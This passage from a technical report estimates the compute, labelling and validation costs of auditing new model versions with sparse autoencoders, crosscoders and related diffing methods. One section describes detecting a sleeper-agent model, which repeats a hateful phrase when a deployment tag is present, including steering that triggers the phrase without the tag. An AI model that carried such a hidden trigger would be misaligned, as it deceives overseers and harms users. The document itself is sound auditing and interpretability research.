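Most of the width comes from the cosine cut-off, and auditors can narrow it by testing a sample of old labels on shared features with high, medium and low cosines. If the labels still fit at 0.7, for example, features above 0.7 need not count as changed. Auditors should choose the other cut-offs before they see the results, repeat the training with at least three seeds and report the spread. They should also name the layer, the text and the dictionary size, because q depends on all three. If they matched separately trained dictionaries, they should also report the noise floor.

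An estimate of the saving can still be useful when the range for q is wide. In the invented budget used earlier, raising q from 0.2 to 33 per cent lowers the saving from 19 to 13 per cent. The same range would change the saving far more if most of the budget went to labelling. For the Gemma pair, a fair entry in an audit plan would be "q between 0.2 and 33 per cent at layer 13, one training run, features account for 59 per cent of the difference in output".

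## Computing cost of a crosscoder against a fresh dictionary

A crosscoder takes about twice as much computing as a fresh dictionary of the same size, because it does the same work for two models instead of one. Auditors who kept the old model's activations can reduce this to about one and a half times. Other ways to compare two versions take less computing, but each misses some kind of change.

### Counting the operations

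An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector of d numbers into F feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns those strengths back into d numbers. Each is a table of F × d weights, so the SAE has about 2Fd weights.

Using a weight once takes one multiplication and one addition, so running the SAE on one token takes 4Fd operations. Training must also work out how the loss would change with each weight and each intermediate value, which takes about twice as many operations as running it. For T tokens this gives

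SAE training ≈ 12·F·d·T

A crosscoder over two models of the same width has an encoder and a decoder for each model, so it has 4Fd weights and takes about 24·F·d·T operations to train.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed to collect activations. A language model with P parameters takes about 2P operations to process a token, and a crosscoder requires running both models on each token. For a mixture-of-experts model, P counts only the parameters used per token.

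Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 features on models with about 8 billion parameters and activations 4,096 wide. They trained for 100,000 steps of 2,048 activation pairs each, or about 205 million pairs in total, using each of the 100 million pairs they had collected about twice. With these settings, the formulas give the following counts.

| | Fresh SAE | Crosscoder | Crosscoder, old activations kept |
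|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Training operations per token | 6.4 billion | 12.9 billion | 12.9 billion |
| Training, total | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Collecting activations | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Relative to a fresh SAE | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |

Keeping the old activations is usually worth it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who trained a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calculate in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. If 100 days cost a tenth, a year would cost a little over a third. In the example above, the activations from one layer of one model take up 1.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision. However, the new version must be run on the same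 text as the old one, so auditors cannot add new kinds of text without running the old model again.

### When collection outweighs training

A single run of a model yields activations from every layer, but each layer needs its own dictionary. If auditors study n layers and train on each stored activation e times, collection costs more than training when

P > 6·F·d·n·e

In the example, with one layer and one pass over the data, the threshold is 3.2 billion parameters. With two passes it is 6.4 billion, so for an 8-billion-parameter model, collecting activations and training the dictionary take similar amounts of compute. With three layers and two passes the threshold rises to 19 billion, and training takes most of the compute for that model. Auditors who need only a middle layer can stop each run there, which halves the compute for collection and doubles the threshold. The threshold is the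 same for a crosscoder, because collection and training both take twice the compute, unless the auditors already have the old model's activations.

The count for training assumes that the computer performs every multiplication, including those by zero. Since only about 200 features are active on a typical token, most of that work is unnecessary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes GPU routines that skip the zeros and in theory cut the computing by up to a factor of six, leaving only the encoder's forward pass, at 2Fd operations per token. The saving may be smaller in practice. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives a similar count for dictionaries that span many layers, but in its count the encoder's weight gradient still takes full-size multiplications, which would leave about 4Fd for an ordinary SAE.

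These routines help SAEs and crosscoders alike, so a crosscoder still takes twice as much compute. But with them, collecting activations takes more compute than training the dictionary for almost any model worth auditing. At the sixfold limit, the model size where this begins, for one layer and one pass, falls to about 0.5 billion parameters.

### Reported figures against the formula

Lieberum and colleagues' timings fit this operation count. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google processor, and each batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds at 50.8 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At a nominal peak of 123 trillion operations per second per chip, each batch took 2.25 × 10¹³ operations. The formula gives 2.31 × 10¹³ for activations 3,584 wide, the width of Gemma 2 9B. The match mainly confirms that the team counts operations in the same way, because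 utilisation is calculated from such a count.

The cross-architecture study used far more GPU time than the formula suggests. An H100 has a nominal peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, collecting the activations would take 1.8 GPU-hours and training the crosscoder 1.5. Of the 96 GPU-hours that Jiralerspong and Bricken report, 72 went to collection and 24 to training, so collection ran at about 1 per cent of peak speed and training at about 3 per cent.

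Eight TPUv3 chips have about the same combined peak throughput as one H100. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, the TPUs would process 8 billion tokens in 24 hours, while the crosscoder processed 205 million pairs.

Some of the gap comes from work that the formula leaves out. The two researchers had to match tokens between models that split text differently. They also used an auxiliary loss to revive unused features, which added about 10 per cent, and a memory-saving technique that repeats some calculations. Slow data loading could explain much of the rest, since Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied with data. Researchers who run an experiment only a few times also have little reason to tune it for speed.

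An estimate should therefore take ratios and scaling from the formula, and the absolute number of GPU-hours from a short trial on the estimator's own hardware. Repeat runs take fewer GPU-hours than the first because they reuse the activations. At the reported speeds, three crosscoders with different seeds would take 144 GPU-hours (72 to collect the activations and 24 for each run), or $432 at the $3 per hour assumed earlier.

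### From layers to models

The table compares dictionaries of equal size, which may differ in quality. The best evidence on quality comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who compared a crosscoder over all 18 layers of one model with a separate SAE for each layer.

Training a crosscoder with F features over L layers takes as much compute as training L SAEs with F features each. This carries over exactly to two models, because the number of operations depends on the number and width of the activation vectors, not on where they come from.

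They also found that at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing as the set of SAEs to reach the same loss. If the same ratio held for a crosscoder trained on two models, it would need about four times as much computing as one fresh SAE, twice as much because it covers a second model and twice again to reach the same loss.

This result may not carry over. How efficiently a crosscoder learns should depend on how similar its inputs are. Across the 18 layers, most features grew and faded, and their directions drifted substantially. The same layer in two versions of one model should be much more alike, and in Claude 3 Sonnet almost all shared features pointed the same way in both versions. The extra compute may then be well below a factor of two, though it could be higher for two models with no training in common. A range of two to four times the compute needed to train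 a fresh SAE seems reasonable, with versions from the same pretrained base probably near the lower end.

With the same total number of features, however, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate SAEs because it didn't use several features for one concept that appears in several layers. This matters for an audit because each feature may need a label.

### Applying or fine-tuning the old dictionary

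Applying the old SAE unchanged requires no further training. Auditors still have to run the new version, but finding the active features adds only 2Fd operations per token, about 7 per cent of the operations used to run the 8-billion-parameter model itself.

When a new version has a concept that the old one lacked, the concept either ends up in the old SAE's reconstruction error or activates features that don't describe it. A rise in the error is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute to check, though it doesn't show what has changed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total training compute. How well old SAEs fit new versions depends on the pretrained base, as a later section discusses.

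Another option is to continue training the old SAE on the new version's activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models, starting from the base models' SAEs. They report that it sped up training and let them compare the new dictionaries directly with the originals. Each feature keeps its number in the new dictionary, so auditors can measure how far its direction has turned without matching features across separate training runs.

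If the fine-tuning uses a fraction r of the original number of training tokens, it takes r times as much compute as training a fresh SAE. But the number of features stays the same, so a new concept has to take over an old feature or share one. Features can also move because the text changed, even if the model represents the concept as before.

### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. They start with an SAE trained on the old model's activations on ordinary text and fine-tune it along two paths.

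1. On the data-first path, they fine-tune the SAE on the old model reading the new text, which includes the data used to fine-tune the model. They then switch to the new model reading the same text.
2. On the model-first path, they fine-tune the SAE on the new model reading the ordinary text, then switch to the new model reading the new text.
3. For each feature, they calculate the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the last step of each path.
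4. They select the features whose similarity is below 0.7 on both paths.

The last step changes only the model on one path and only the text on the other. A feature whose direction changes sharply in both steps responds to both the new model and the new text, so it is a good candidate for behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden trigger. This one repeats a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 met the criterion, and Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Steering with one of the features made the model produce the phrase without the tag. A crosscoder had also found features for the behaviour but had not separated them from many unrelated ones.

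The method also raises false alarms easily. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected features, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Steering with those features did not produce it. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so auditors who use it should expect more validation work.

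The method needs four fine-tuning runs. If each run uses a fraction r of the original tokens, the four together take 4r times as much compute as training a fresh SAE. The method therefore uses less compute than a fresh SAE if r is below a quarter, and less than a crosscoder if r is below half. In a replication on a 33-million-parameter model, all training and experiments took under an hour on one consumer GPU. This makes the technique easy to try, but it is weak evidence of the compute needed for a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

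Stage-wise diffing works only for two checkpoints of the same model, so it cannot compare releases with different pretrained bases. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. If the new model's whole representation has rotated without affecting behaviour, many features will appear to have changed.

### Dictionaries that concentrate on differences

An SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations has the same number of weights as an ordinary SAE of the same size. Training it takes half as much compute as training a crosscoder, but both models must still process the text. It can also be much smaller, because it doesn't have to represent what the models share.

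Subtraction requires activations of the same width in a shared coordinate system, which normally means a common pretrained base. It would have been impossible for one pair of models in the cross-architecture study, whose activations had 4,096 and 2,880 entries. Subtraction also discards the original strengths. If a concept's strength rises from 1 to 1.2, the difference is 0.2, the same as for a new concept with a strength of 0.2. An auditor would want to treat these cases differently, since the existing concept's old label may still fit.

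*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps both models in the dictionary and adds the difference to the training objective:

L = reconstruction error + λₛ · sparsity + λ_Δ · ‖Δ − (W_new − W_old) · z_Δ‖²

Δ is the new model's activation minus the old one's, W_new and W_old are the two decoders, and z_Δ holds the strengths of the features not reserved as shared. The last term penalises failure to capture small activation differences, which ordinary crosscoders tend to miss. It leaves out the shared features, a fifth of the dictionary, so they cannot be used to reconstruct the difference. The weight λ_Δ is only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

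The researchers also designed the training text to bring out differences between the models. They sampled 200,000 prompts, had the old model answer half and the new model the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens. Leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the results much, so auditors without access to that data can still use the method.

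For Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary had only 20,480 features, so training it takes about a third as much compute as training a fresh SAE with 131,072 features. But it has room for only about 4,100 features that the two models share, so it cannot replace a full inventory of the new version. The method also needs two models with the same architecture.

The next table applies the operation counts to all these options for an 8-billion-parameter model, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. It assumes that each fine-tuning run uses a tenth of the original tokens, and that the auditors kept the old SAE but no old activations.

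| Method | Training | Collecting and encoding | Total | Relative to a fresh SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE unchanged | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Old SAE, fine-tuned once | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stage-wise diffing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fresh SAE | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Difference SAE, same size | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Crosscoder | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2 |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

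The unchanged SAE takes more compute than the fine-tuned one in the table only because it is run on all 100 million tokens. On a tenth of the text, it would take less. *Delta-Crosscoder* takes the most compute despite its small dictionary, because it uses each token once and so needs twice as many tokens. Running the models to collect activations makes up 94 per cent of its total, even excluding the compute for generating the responses, so shrinking the dictionary saves little.

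### What a full set of dictionaries costs

The examples so far cover one layer, but a thorough audit might need dictionaries throughout the model. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features. They cover every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2's 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most were trained at several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000 SAEs.

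Lieberum and colleagues report that training their SAEs took over 20 per cent of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Both figures come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations. On H100s at half their peak speed, this would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, or $105,000 at $3 per hour. Replacing every SAE with a crosscoder of the same size would roughly double the cost, and the increase alone would be about twice the $50,144 budget of the invented fresh audit.

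Much of this compute is due to the amount of training text. Each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with 205 million pairs for the crosscoder above. Comparing a fresh dictionary with a crosscoder is fair only if both get a similar amount of training. Comparing a crosscoder trained on 200 million tokens with an SAE trained on 8 billion would show a false saving.

Storage also grows quickly. Activations for 8 billion tokens from a single site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the original Gemma Scope project stored about 20 pebibytes in total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers five Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, required about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. Its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in the original.

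Dictionaries that link several layers are harder still to scale. If each layer has its own features and each feature helps rebuild all later layers, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made this growth roughly linear by skipping operations on zeros, but the number of weights still grows with the square. They limited their crosscoders to four layers per model, and trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

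Crosscoders that connect layers of one model also trained faster when they were built from finished single-layer SAEs. Auditors might be able to start a two-version crosscoder from the old version's SAE in the same way, but this result doesn't cover two versions, so the saving there is unknown.

### How many labels pay for a crosscoder

A crosscoder can save money only if auditors then label or validate less.

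For small models, the crosscoder's extra computing cost is easy to recover. If a fresh SAE takes half of the crosscoder's reported 96 GPU-hours, the crosscoder adds 48 GPU-hours, or $144. Labelling costs about 7.6 cents per feature under the earlier assumptions, so auditors would recover the $144 by reusing about 1,900 labels, or 1.4 per cent of the dictionary. If the crosscoder needs four times as much training as the SAE to reach equal loss, instead of twice as much, they would need to reuse about 2.2 per cent.

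For a frontier model, running the old version again can cost more than labelling the dictionary. Suppose the new version uses 800 billion parameters per token, 100 times as many as in the example, and the dictionary and text stay the same size. Running the old version again for the comparison would cost about $270 on H100s at half their peak speed. At the speed of the cross-architecture study, it would cost $10,800, compared with $10,000 for labelling the entire dictionary. A developer that expects to compare versions should therefore store the old model's activations during the first audit, and tune its collection code before relying on any saving from labels.

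## Labelling features and carrying old labels forward

Labelling all 131,072 features of the cross-architecture dictionary costs about $19,000 with the model that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, and under $200 with the cheapest current model from the same company. The savings from reusing old labels therefore depend heavily on which model would write new ones. Reuse is also harder than the cost formula implies, because a crosscoder learns its features from scratch. Someone has to find the old label for each shared feature and check that it still fits.

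### Writing a label and scoring it

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual four-step procedure for labelling features and provides a software library for it, delphi, which Jiralerspong and Bricken also used.

1. Run the dictionary over a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Choose example texts for each feature and mark the tokens on which it is active. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 10 texts with the strongest activation. Paulo and colleagues took 40 texts of 32 tokens each, sampled more broadly.
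3. Ask a language model for a short description of what the marked passages have in common.
4. Give the label to a judge, also a language model, along with some texts on which the feature is active and some on which it is not, and ask which ones match.

The detection score is the share of texts that the judge classifies correctly. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 10 strongly activating texts and 10 random ones, and called a feature interpretable if it scored at least 80 per cent, or 16 out of 20. Their average score was 88 per cent. A judge guessing at random would get 16 or more right only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the label is related to the feature.

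A label can pass a test against random texts without being precise, because random texts are easy to reject. If a feature stands for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the label "Chinese politics" would probably pass too, since few random texts mention China. Labels based only on the strongest examples also tend to be too narrow, and Paulo and colleagues found that they lose accuracy on texts where the feature is only weakly active. The judge may also see texts that the labelling model has already seen. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this was true of 10 of the 50 texts delphi used to test each feature's label.

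A low score doesn't make a feature irrelevant either. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words about reputation, though the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have excluded it.

In fuzzing, another common scoring method, the judge sees marked tokens and decides whether they fit the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2, using partly reconstructed marks. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Detection is safer for checking old labels because it has no marks to exploit. Auditors should still run a control with labels swapped between features. If the swapped labels score much above 50 per cent, the judge can work out the answer from the texts alone.

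### What the labels cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At the query length assumed earlier, Jiralerspong and Bricken's 500,000 queries (3.8 per feature) cost $18,750, or 65 times the $288 of GPU time.

Paulo and colleagues' figures provide a check on the token assumption. Their detection test uses 17,000 input and 240 output tokens for 100 texts, so 20 texts should take a fifth of that. If writing the label takes another 1,500 input and 150 output tokens (a guess), each feature costs 8.8 cents and the whole dictionary costs $11,600. The actual cost was probably between $11,600 and $18,750.

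Anthropic has since retired Opus 4.1 except on two cloud platforms. Its newer models cost less per token but split the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens. The next table accounts for the extra tokens, which raises the $10,000 given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 to $13,000.

| Labelling model | All 131,072 features | 13,108 exclusive features | 6,554 new-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $18,750 | $1,875 | $938 |
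| Claude Fable 5.2 | $13,000 | $1,300 | $650 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6,500 | $650 | $325 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $163 | $16 | $8 |

Anthropic's discount for jobs that can wait halves all of these costs. The lower costs assume that the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features. The 10 per cent share of exclusive features was set in advance, so it is not a measurement of q.

Labelling features with open models was already cheap in 2024. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B at $200 per million features. Scoring a label on 100 texts cost 0.59 cents with the same model and 5.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The $200 figure looks low, because at the token price implied by the scoring costs, the 40 example texts used to write each label would alone cost more than twice as much.

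Scoring a label on that many texts costs several times as much as writing it, so auditors who reuse old labels save little unless they re-score only a sample of them. In the 8.8-cent estimate, scoring on just 20 texts accounts for 5.5 cents, so reusing all the labels but re-scoring each one would cut the bill by only 38 per cent.

A cheaper check uses a small embedding model to turn the label and each text into vectors, then compares them. This costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Its scores correlated less well with human ratings than detection scores did (0.32 compared with 0.59), but it is good enough for a rough first sort.

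Reusing labels saves almost nothing overall with the cheapest labelling model. If labelling costs $163 in the invented budget from the first section, reusing 94 per cent of the labels saves $153, but the crosscoder adds $144 in computing costs. The net saving is $9 on a budget of about $40,000. Such a small model may not write good enough labels, however. Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote better ones, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 did little better than Llama 70B with a prompt tuned for Llama. A trial on a few hundred features would show whether the small model's labels are good enough for a given dictionary.

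If labels are this cheap, the expert work attached to them is more valuable to carry forward. Validating 100 suspects costs $10,000 in the same budget. Auditors can use a finding about an old feature only if they can identify that feature in the new dictionary.

### Why shared features arrive without labels

Each old label belongs to a numbered feature in the old SAE, but feature 5,000 in a new crosscoder has no connection with feature 5,000 in that SAE. The formula's labelling term, (q·N + s)·l, therefore holds only if auditors can match each shared feature to its old label. Otherwise they must label all N features, and the first crosscoder saves no labelling.

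If auditors read only the exclusive features and left the shared ones unlabelled, they couldn't search the shared features for deception, for instance, or tell what a feature stands for when its direction has changed between versions.

The usual remedy is to match features by direction, comparing each crosscoder feature's direction in the old model with the old SAE's directions at the same layer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accepts the nearest direction if it meets the same 0.7 cut-off that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Even two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their features, so many of the crosscoder's shared features will have no match in the old SAE. Others have two candidates, depending on whether encoder or decoder directions are compared. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Google's public Gemma features to those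 of its own SAE both ways. Most features with similar decoder directions also had similar encoder directions, but a smaller group matched a different feature in each comparison.

A label describes the texts that activate a feature, so similar activations matter more for labels than similar directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this similarity as

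ρ = E[h_old · h_new] / √(E[h_old²] · E[h_new²])

Here h_old and h_new are the two features' strengths on the same token, and E is the average over many tokens. ρ is 1 if the strengths always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the features are never active together. The researchers prove that the two kinds of similarity can differ completely. For example, if two features have the same direction, but one is active only in English prose and the other only in computer code, their cosine similarity is 1 and ρ is 0. A label that fits one is then wrong for the other.

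Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches in two image models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A simple calculation, which doesn't require running the rest of the model, predicted the result with at most 1.3 per cent errors on the first set of test images:

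error = 1 + r² − 2 · r · c · ρ

In this formula, c is the cosine similarity of the directions, and r is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's. The rule predicts a pass if the error is at most 0.25. If the strengths are equal, c · ρ must be at least 0.875, so a pair with 0.9 on both measures fails. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 fails no matter how well its activations agree. A label may still fit when the match is looser than this, because it only has to describe the texts. Li also wanted to test whether matched features keep their names, but the image annotations provided names for too few features to tell.

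One-to-one matching also fails when the new dictionary divides a concept differently. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if an old feature splits into parts that are never active together, ρ for each part is the square root of its share of the old feature's energy (its average squared strength). Each part therefore scores 0.71 if there are two equal parts and 0.58 if there are three. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three parts would lose the old label, although together they cover the same texts as the old feature.

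If a part does pass, the old label may be too broad for it. The same researchers compared two SAEs trained on a small story-writing model, each with a feature for words like "mom" and "dad". Their method assigned almost 99 per cent of one feature's energy to the other, but this made up only 55 per cent of the other's energy, so a label written for the broader feature would overstate what the narrower one covers.

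*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an average reconstruction score of 0.221 when researchers transferred attribution graphs between seeds by matching features one-to-one. Allowing up to 32 features to stand in for each original raised the score to 0.568. Combining features this way is little help with labels, though, because a reader could not do much with a mixture of 32 labels.

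### Keeping the old feature numbers

Fine-tuning the old dictionary on the new model version avoids having to match old features to new ones, because each feature keeps its number and therefore its label. But a feature keeps its label even when it has come to represent a different concept, and a wrong label is worse than a missing one because nobody knows to check it. Measuring how much each feature's direction has changed will catch some of these cases. Auditors should also calculate the correlation (ρ) between the activations of the old and retrained features, since a feature can keep its direction but become active on different texts.

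For models that don't share a coordinate system, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes using a learned map between their activations to transfer a trained SAE from one model to another. This should work best for concepts that both models represent similarly. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the same kind of map to test whether a feature is exclusive to one model, reasoning that such a feature should be hard to transfer.

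A third option is to keep one dictionary for several versions. A team could label one crosscoder in full, keep its list of features fixed, and learn only new directions and a small set of extra features for new concepts in each later version. If the first version needs full labelling and each of the next three needs 6 per cent as much, the average is 29.5 per cent, so the team saves about 70 per cent of the labelling instead of the 94 per cent in the invented budget. Keeping the list for longer would lower the average, but the dictionary would describe each new version less well.

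### Testing a sample of carried-over labels

Whichever method they use, auditors need to know how many carried-over labels are wrong. They can pick features at random, collect new texts from the new version, and recalculate each old label's detection score.

If a share p of all carried-over labels would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

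p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 checks, the bound is 1.0 per cent. In a crosscoder with 117,964 shared features, like Jiralerspong and Bricken's, that still allows for almost 1,200 wrong labels. The bound rises with each failure.

| Failures in 300 checks | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

The number of texts per check matters as much as the number of checks. With 20 texts, a label with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores below 80 per cent about 4 per cent of the time. In a sample of 300 such labels, about 13 would fail by chance, and the auditors would report an upper bound of nearly 7 per cent even though nothing was wrong. With 100 texts, fewer than one in 1,000 would fail by chance. At Opus 4.1 prices, a check with 100 texts costs 27 cents, so 300 checks cost $82.

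Real detection scores also depend on which example texts are used. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly in two language models. Stable differences between features explained only 7 to 18 per cent of the variation in scores when they redrew the example texts at random, but 82 to 93 per cent when they only reworded the labels. Average scores were much steadier than individual ones. For one of the models, the mean ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text.

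A single low score is weak evidence against an old label. Auditors can reduce the noise by writing a fresh label for each sampled feature and scoring both labels on the same texts. If both score low, the feature is hard to describe or the texts are unsuitable, but if only the old label scores low, it no longer fits.

The bound covers only labels that would fail the test. An old label that has become too broad may still pass if the other texts are random, so some of those texts should be near misses, such as neutral articles about Chinese politics for the party-alignment feature.

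### Sampling by risk

A low average error rate is weak evidence that the few features that matter most for safety are labelled correctly. Suppose 50 of the 117,964 shared features are relevant to safety and only those 50 have wrong labels. The overall error rate is then 0.04 per cent, far below the 1 per cent bound, and a random sample of 300 features has an 88 per cent chance of including none of them.

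Rare features are also more likely to differ between SAEs. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds, the weakest features, which together had about 10 per cent of the activation energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch between dictionaries. Labels for rare features are also harder to test. When Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-feature SAE over 10 million tokens, 15 per cent of its features never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1 per cent. If auditors cannot find enough texts to test a label, they should count it as unverified, not as a pass.

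It is better to divide the features by risk and check every feature in the riskiest group. Jiralerspong and Bricken already prompt the labelling model to flag features related to harms such as deception, censorship or security vulnerabilities. If 1,000 shared features are flagged, checking them all on 100 texts costs $273. Checking another 300 features with weak matches or little activity, and 300 of the rest, would bring the total to $437. Each group needs its own error rate, because a combined rate would again hide the failures.

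However, the flags come from the same labels the auditors are testing, so a feature that has taken on a dangerous role but kept a harmless old label would end up in the low-risk group. The group that auditors check completely should therefore also include features that are unusually active when the new version misbehaves in tests, whatever their labels.

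## Validating the features a comparison flags

A flagged feature may mean that the new version behaves differently, but most flagged features don't lead to a confirmed difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken flagged 1,063 exclusive features in four models and presented eight with a clear effect on behaviour. Automatic tests can sort the candidates for about 50 cents per feature. People therefore do most of the validation work, which is reading the results and deciding what they mean.

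### From a label to a confirmed effect

The two researchers recommend a workflow they call "screen and verify", which has four steps.

1. Filter by label. Only features that Claude flagged as potentially harmful when it labelled them go further.
2. Steer the model with the feature and check whether its text moves towards a recognisable theme.
3. Test whether the effect transfers to the other model.
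4. Write prompts for the specific behaviour and measure how steering changes the answers.

Steering replaces the activation x at every token with

x′ = x + α · s · d

Here d is the feature's direction, s is the feature's highest activation in the training data, and α is the steering strength. A strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest level that occurs naturally.

For the transfer test, the researchers train a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to translate the feature's direction. Both models then answer three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at 11 strengths from 0 to 10. Claude first rates how clearly the original model's answers follow a theme, and features that score below 3 out of 5 drop out. It then rates the similarity of the two models' changes from 1 to 5, which gives

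exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over. For example, a feature labelled as floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort at strength 5. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Claude found no similarity between the two outputs, so the feature scored 5. But Qwen's text had broken down, so the score might only mean the translation failed.

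Even a correct score of 5 doesn't make a feature important. A random sample of features with perfect scores includes ones for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and dowries.

In the last, more specific step, the researchers tested party alignment in Qwen by steering the model on 30 prompts at 17 strengths from −4 to 4, and Claude graded every answer for alignment and coherence. The coherence grade matters because strong steering can garble the text. GPT-OSS-20B mentioned ChatGPT reliably only at strengths where its answers were already becoming incoherent, so that result is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does.

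### What the tests cost per feature

Three prompts at 11 strengths in two models make 66 answers per feature, each up to 200 tokens long. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model costs about two cents of GPU time, even at the slow speed of the cross-architecture study. If Claude rates each prompt separately, it needs three calls to rate clarity and three to rate similarity. The six calls cost about 50 cents at Opus 4.1 prices, assuming they use about 27,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens in total, which is a guess that allows for full-length answers.

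Steering and transfer testing cost about 51 cents per feature, or $129 for the 251 features flagged in Qwen. Testing all 6,553 of Qwen's exclusive features would cost about $3,400. That may be worth paying if auditors don't trust the labels, since the filter discards any dangerous feature with a harmless label.

The purpose-written test takes more queries. Thirty prompts at 17 strengths in both models make 1,020 answers, and Claude grades each one separately. At 1,500 input and 50 output tokens per grade, grading costs about $27 per feature. Someone also has to write the prompts and a grading scale with examples. The copyright feature needed two sets of prompts, one requesting protected text and one with harmless questions, because the researchers wanted to see both missing and excessive refusals.

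### From 26,172 candidates to eight findings

The next table shows the results of each screening step for the exclusive features of all four models. A feature is live if it still activates on some text, and interpretable if its label passes the detection test.

| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 | 26,172 |
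| Live | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 | 24,144 |
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 | 20,093 |
| Flagged by label | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 | 1,063 |
| Presented with clear steering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

About one in 133 flagged features became a finding, as did about one in 3,300 exclusive features. Only five of the eight findings went through the purpose-written test. The other three are narrower political features. The evidence for them is their top exclusivity scores and what Qwen wrote in response to a generic prompt when steered with them.

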